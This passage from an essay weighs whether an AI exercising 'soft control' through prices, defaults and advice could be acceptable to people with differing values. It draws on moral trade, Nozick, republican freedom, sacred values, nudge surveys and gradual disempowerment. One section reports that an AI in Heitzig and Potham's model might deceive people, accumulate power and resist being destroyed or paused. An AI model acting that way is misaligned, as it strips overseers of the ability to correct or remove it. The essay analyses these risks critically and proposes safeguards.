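An AI that protected people's ability to refuse its terms would still steer them whenever it set a price or gave advice. People with very different aims might accept this more readily than outright prohibitions, because soft control lets each person keep what matters most to them and give way on something else.

### What each person gives up

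Suppose a government wants less hunting and fewer street festivals. In a town of 100 people, half value a year's hunting at $1,000 and the festivals at $50, and the other half value them the other way round. A ban on both costs each person $1,050. If the government instead charges $100 a year for each activity, the first half pay to hunt and skip the festivals, and the other half do the opposite. Each person then loses $150, which is the $100 charge plus the $50 value of the activity they skip.

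A person who values an activity at v loses v if the government bans it. If the government charges p for it instead, the person can pay or give up the activity, so they lose v or p, whichever is smaller. No one therefore loses more under the charge than under the ban, whatever they value.

But 50 people still hunt and 50 still go to the festivals. To end both activities, the government would have to charge more than $1,000 for each, and then everybody would lose as much as under the ban. Soft control accommodates people's different values only to the extent that the controller accepts partial success.

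The claim also depends on comparing the charge with a ban. Compared with being left alone, everybody pays or gives up $150, and a government may charge for many things it wouldn't dare to ban. The neighbours who can't sleep during the festivals might prefer the ban. Measuring every value in dollars also hides the unequal pressure that prices put on rich and poor, and leaves out values that people refuse to measure in money.

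### Trading between moral views

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people can gain from trade because their moral views differ, much as they can when their tastes differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor. Victoria agrees to give them 1% of hers if Paul stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but by changing his diet he gets several hundred dollars a year to poor people. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

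Even people with opposite views can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they agree to send both to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

The deal can work even if each of them thinks their own campaign is more effective. Let e be what Rebecca thinks a dollar achieves for the other side, as a fraction of what it achieves for hers, and let k be how good she thinks a dollar to Oxfam is on the same scale. The two campaign donations are worth 1,000(1 − e) to her and the Oxfam donations are worth 2,000k, so she agrees when:

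k > (1 − e)/2

If she thinks her own side is twice as effective, e is 0.5, and Oxfam only needs to be a little more than a quarter as good as her campaign.

Choosing at random can help when no single option suits both sides. Suppose two people each plan to spend Sunday on their own cause, which would be worth 5 to each of them. Working together on one cause would be worth 12 to the person whose cause it is and 4 to the other. Neither would agree outright to work on the other's cause, but tossing a coin to choose the cause gives each an expected value of 8.

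Most moral outlooks allow such deals. People who judge acts by their results usually don't mind who brings about a good result. People who believe in strict duties can't trade away a duty, but none of Ord's examples requires them to. For those who care mainly about virtue, Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become compassionate by acting compassionately, even if they start for another reason.

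Trust is harder to arrange. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating meat in secret. Receipts, regular checks or a deposit could help with this in many deals. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal, which even Paul may not know. The law has been an obstacle too. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic donations against Republican ones and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, after American election regulators split 3–3 on its founder's questions about the rules.

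Ord measures the gains from each trade against the default, which is what the two sides would have done without the trade. Victoria and Paul don't control each other's default, but a powerful controller may be able to control the other side's. Ord worries that someone might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. A government could do the same on a much larger scale by announcing a rule it doesn't want and then selling exemptions. Both sides would gain compared with the rule, but the rule is the wrong baseline.

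### Many communities under one framework

Nozick reached a similar conclusion about whole societies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his view that there is no reason to expect "one community which will serve as ideal for all people". He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. The state would protect everyone's rights, stop communities from attacking one another and let members leave.

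Robert Nozick began with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and the people in it can do the same. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another they would rather live in and think would last. Different people end up in different stable worlds. Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains that real communities correspond to these worlds only if nobody forces members to stay and switching communities involves no expense or other burden.

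The second condition is very demanding. Suppose a woman's community is worth 60 to her and another would be worth 100, but by moving she would lose friends and work worth 50 to her. She stays, and looks just like a neighbour who thinks the place is perfect. A controller that took low turnover as a sign of consent would be wrong about her.

Bader finds that Nozick's arguments don't establish what Nozick wanted them to. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports a related objection from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who denies that Nozick's framework is the same as the minimal state he defended.

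The framework also can't satisfy everyone. Nozick accepted that it suits people who want to live by their own ideals, or to persuade others to share them, but not people who want to impose one way of life on everybody. Many ordinary moral views, including views on abortion and the treatment of animals, are partly about how other people live. Moral trade helps with some of these disagreements, but someone who thinks a practice is murder is unlikely to accept a deal that only reduces it.

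Soft control is harder to escape when people can leave their town but not the controller's reach. If the government in the earlier example charges every town $100 for hunting, moving to another town doesn't help the hunters. Nozick's argument supports a controller that settles disputes between communities far better than it supports one that has its own aims and applies the same charges everywhere.

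### A kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, would object that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he traces this idea to ancient Rome, where being unfree meant having a *dominus*, or master. The standard example is a slave with a gentle master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a well-meaning master has a protected right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases. If freedom is only the absence of interference, slaves whose master leaves them alone are quite free. Republicans think this is plainly wrong and define freedom as the absence of domination.

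This objection still applies when a supplier's surcharge is low, if the supplier could set any surcharge tomorrow. Firm 10 may never pay a surcharge, but its managers have a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier and keep their criticisms to themselves. Oberman's model treats advice similarly, since it measures what people could still count on if the adviser turned against them.

Soft control also does not always dominate people less than hard restriction does. A ban that voters can repeal may dominate them less than a modest fee set by an owner who answers to nobody. The republican tradition has long recognised domination by the state and by private parties, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Roman terms *imperium* and *dominium*.

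Some defenders of the older view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that it can explain what is wrong with having a kindly master. A slave who will probably be beaten for speaking frankly has lost the option of speaking frankly and staying safe. If the chance of a beating is tiny whatever he does, they think he has lost less. Critics also point out that a large enough group of citizens could always gang up on one person, so nobody can be completely free from domination.

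These replies weaken the claim that unused power is always as bad as power in use, but the practical worry remains because people rarely know how likely a powerful actor is to change its mind. A better reply is that courts, fixed terms and elections can check a controller without making it stop using prices or defaults. That reply works for a computing supplier, but if an AI is stronger than everyone who might check it, Pettit's objection still applies however well the AI behaves.

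### Voluntary and still wrong

Ruth Grant, an American political theorist, objects to judging incentives only by whether people are free to refuse them. In *Ethics and Incentives*, Grant (2006) treats an incentive as a form of power because it is a way to get other people to do what one wants. She proposes three standards: whether the purpose is legitimate, whether people act voluntarily, and what the incentive does to their character.

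In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant applies this to paying poor people to take part in research. Nobody would worry much about payment for a questionnaire. But if the research involves painful procedures, she says we should first ask whether anyone should do this to people at all, and only then whether the payment is too tempting. She adds that mice in a maze also have choices.

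Grant's standard of character covers what an incentive implies about the person receiving it. Offering someone money suggests that they wouldn't do the thing for its own sake. Grant says people tend to find this insulting when the money replaces persuasion, controls small details of their work, or rewards what they would have done out of generosity. She is also suspicious of some defaults. One of her children attended a college that added a small political donation to the bill unless students opted out, which she thought wrongly implied that everyone there shared the same views.

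She also doesn't rank persuasion above bargaining and bargaining above coercion. In an interview published by the CFA Institute, she asks what is wrong with using coercion to enforce just laws, and whether fraud is better than a fair fight. Her questions are a useful reminder that an instrument doesn't need less justification just because it is soft.

Some of the earlier cases are clear by her standards. If the computing supplier made its customers promise never to criticise it, the condition would fail even if all 100 firms accepted it, because silencing critics isn't a legitimate purpose for renting out machines. Requiring a safety test would meet her standards much better.

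But the standards are less helpful when people disagree about purposes, which is the problem soft control was supposed to ease. Victoria thinks a tax on meat has a legitimate purpose, but Paul may not. One reply is that people with different values can agree to rule out some purposes, such as protecting the controller from criticism, without agreeing on what the controller should promote. Defenders of prices could also answer the charge about character by arguing that people who ban something assume nobody has a good enough reason to do it, while a price at least lets people judge their own reasons.

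### Values that are not for sale

Some people become less willing to give something up when offered money for it. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) by surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. They asked whether participants would ever trade away something central to the conflict, such as land or the right of refugees to return, however much their people gained. Those who said never, whom the researchers called "moral absolutists" on that issue, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

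Participants then judged a hypothetical peace deal. The researchers randomly gave them one of three versions, which for one experiment with settlers were:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and takes in no refugees |
| Added benefit | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| Symbolic concession | The same, and Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |

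In other experiments the added benefit was a life free of violence.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who opposed the compromise but weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among absolutists. The symbolic concession reduced both among absolutists. It cut the odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust by almost half, so if 30% had reacted that way to the basic deal, about 18% would have done so with the concession. Yet it didn't make people noticeably more confident that the deal would work.

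The deals were hypothetical, and expressing support for violence is different from committing it. But the researchers surveyed people whom a real settlement would affect, which makes the results more convincing than those of earlier experiments on American students. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran also write in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that offers of material benefits often backfire. According to The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*, the researchers and their colleagues found the same pattern in Iran, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan. Most of this work comes from one group, so independent studies would be valuable.

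A defender of soft control could reply that it doesn't require people to sell what they hold sacred, since they can pay a charge to keep it. This helps only if they can afford the charge, and they may find a fee for worshipping as offensive as a bribe to stop. For a few sacred values, granting an exemption is probably wiser than setting any price.

The experiments also suggest that absolutists can compromise when the other side gives up something of the same kind. This closely resembles moral trade, for which Ord suggests a special currency that buys only moral services, partly because people may be uneasy about exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones. A powerful controller might therefore get further by admitting a past wrong than by raising its offer, though an apology from an AI would mean little if people thought the AI had calculated its effect.

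### Steering that nobody could defend in public

Several kinds of soft control work without people noticing. A shopping agent can favour one store for years, and a chatbot can hide that it is promoting a product. John Rawls's publicity principle, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopted in *Nudge* (2008), rules out policies that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The shopping agent's developer would probably fail this test, since few users would keep a setting if they knew it cost them $150 a year.

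A controller rarely needs to hide a whole policy, even if part of it has to be secret to work. Tax inspectors can't announce whom they will audit, but they can publish the rules for choosing people and keep only the names secret. Openness may also reduce an honest controller's influence less than the controller fears. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, warnings and labels made no statistically significant difference to the chatbot's influence.

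The same result shows why publicity isn't enough. People can know that someone is steering them and still be steered. A majority may also approve of a policy that manipulates a minority. And a very persuasive AI might be able to defend almost anything, so a test that relies on convincing an audience gets weaker as the controller gets more persuasive.

### Nudges, taxes and bans in surveys

Surveys suggest that people accept a good deal of open steering. In *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), Reisch and Sunstein reported strong majority support in six European countries for the kinds of nudge that democratic governments were using or seriously considering, but support was markedly lower in Denmark and Hungary. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber surveyed eight more countries, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa, for *A Worldwide Consensus on Nudging?* (2018). Approval was extremely high in China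 and South Korea and much weaker in Japan.

People were more selective than these averages suggest. Among the least popular ideas in Europe were subliminal messages in cinemas and a default donation to the Red Cross on tax returns. People seem to dislike hidden steering and defaults that spend their money, which seems consistent with Pettit's and Grant's views.

Public support doesn't always fall as measures become more coercive. A 2013 review of health policies by Diepeveen and colleagues found more support for less intrusive measures. But when Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed over 40,000 people in 20 countries about climate policy, taxes on fossil fuels had less support than keeping polluting cars out of city centres. A ban can seem fairer than a tax because rich people can't buy their way out of it, and its cost is also harder to see.

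So people don't generally prefer soft control to hard restriction. They like information and warnings, and often prefer a ban to a price. Their views can also change with experience, as they did in Stockholm. All these surveys asked about particular policies, mostly from governments that voters could remove, so they are weak evidence of whether people would accept the same measures from an AI they couldn't remove.

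### Many acceptable steps

Someone could approve of every step and still object to the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

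As AI systems take over this work, each replacement may make sense to whoever chooses it. A firm saves money, a ministry decides cases faster and a reader gets a better article. But every replacement also makes these institutions depend slightly less on people, which in Emerson's terms reduces people's power. Losses in one area can spread to others, since companies that no longer need workers can spend money lobbying governments that no longer need workers' taxes.

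As a rough illustration, suppose people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions each year. After one year they would still make 95% of the decisions they make now, but only 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50. They would never face a single choice between keeping and losing control.

One reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see this coming and vote to stop it. This is plausible early on, while voters still have other sources of influence. But a firm or country that holds back alone may lose to its competitors, so knowing about the problem doesn't solve it. People would have to agree on limits, as they sometimes have with weapons and pollution.

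Another reply is that people don't need jobs to be secure, because they could live on what they own, as pensioners do. But property may protect people's comfort better than their influence. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years, people are more than 11 times richer but own only about 9% of the total. If people own the AI companies, they could earn the higher return too, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns what at the start.

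Kulveit and colleagues argue from how institutions work and do not measure a loss already under way. Their argument is still a serious problem for the idea that soft control is acceptable because each person agrees to each step. People's agreement shows that each step looked worthwhile when they took it, but not whether they would have chosen the whole sequence. Once they have little left to bargain with, it may be too late to ask them.

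### Making human power the goal

A possible answer is to make people's influence the thing an AI tries to preserve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring a person's power by how many possible goals they could attain. For each goal, the AI estimates C, the person's chance of attaining it, reduced if it would take a long time. With the setting that the researchers favour, the person's power in bits is:

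I = log₂(sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain has two bits of power. If each choice had only a 50% chance of working, the squared probabilities would add up to 4 × ¼, or 1, giving zero bits. The AI can use this measure without knowing what anyone wants, which is attractive when people's values differ widely.

The AI then combines everyone's power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have least:

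P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

A higher ξ protects the weakest more. With ξ set at 1, a pair of people with two bits each has a combined score of 1, while a pair in which one person has four bits and the other has none scores about −0.09. The AI would tend to choose actions that keep this score high over time, but not always the action with the highest score, in case the measure is wrong.

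In simple models, this produces some good behaviour. The AI asks people to confirm orders that might be mistakes, avoids giving them more options than they can handle, and makes binding promises so that they can plan. An earlier version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), had the AI assume that people prepare for the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. The AI could then increase their power by promising not to take certain actions, which partly answers Pettit's objection.

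The measure counts all goals alike, which is a weakness here. A person with 1,024 certain options has ten bits, and losing one option lowers that by only about 0.0014 bits, even if it was the freedom to practise their religion. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could give more weight to goals people are likely to have, but it would then have to learn what they want after all.

The protection for the weakest also depends heavily on ξ. If ξ is 1, the AI could take away one person's last bit of choice if this raised two other people from one bit to slightly more than two. ξ would have to be about 33 for no gain to eight billion others to outweigh that loss.

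Heitzig and Potham acknowledge possible side effects. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It might gain more power for itself than for them, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. In their model it would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It might refuse even a pause if people relied on it too much. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are bad, since each occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

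The AI's resistance to being switched off seems the most serious problem. The AI would have more reason to stay on as it became more useful, so people's growing dependence on it would make it harder to remove just when they most needed to be able to remove it.

### Safeguards

A controller that wanted people with different values to accept its power would have to give up some of that power. It could start by making sure they can realistically leave. For the computing supplier, this means using standard software, letting customers take their data with them and not buying its rivals. It should also check whether the people who stay could afford to leave, since low turnover may only mean that moving is expensive.

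The supplier should publish its terms, including its defaults and any payments it receives for recommendations. A single public price list would let firms see whether the supplier charges its critics more than its friends. Publication also lets people share what they know and complain together, though the terms can still influence them.

Customers should be able to appeal to someone the supplier can't dismiss, who can reverse decisions and grant exemptions where putting a price on a value would insult the people who hold it. Where possible, the appeal has to be decided before the penalty takes effect, because a start-up that loses its machines for six months may go out of business before it can win its case.

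Limits on combining levers are easy to overlook, because each lever may be acceptable alone. Suppose losing access to the supplier's machines would cost a firm $80,500, losing its bank loan $50,000 and losing its payment service $40,000. Three separate companies could each demand only what their own service is worth to the firm. A single owner of all three could back one demand with the threat of a $170,500 loss. Even firm 100 would then test, and would accept a further $70,500 worth of conditions unrelated to safety. A rule that each condition must relate to the service it comes with, like the one American courts applied to the beach house, would prevent much of this.

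Finally, people need a way to remove the controller. Its authority could expire on a fixed date unless they renew it, but an expiry date does little if nobody can enforce it, as with Goertzel's AI Nanny. People would need to control the off switch themselves and be able to manage without the AI. That could mean keeping a second supplier in business, training staff to do the work by hand and running essential services without the AI for a week each year. These precautions would be expensive, and they would look wasteful as long as the AI behaved well.
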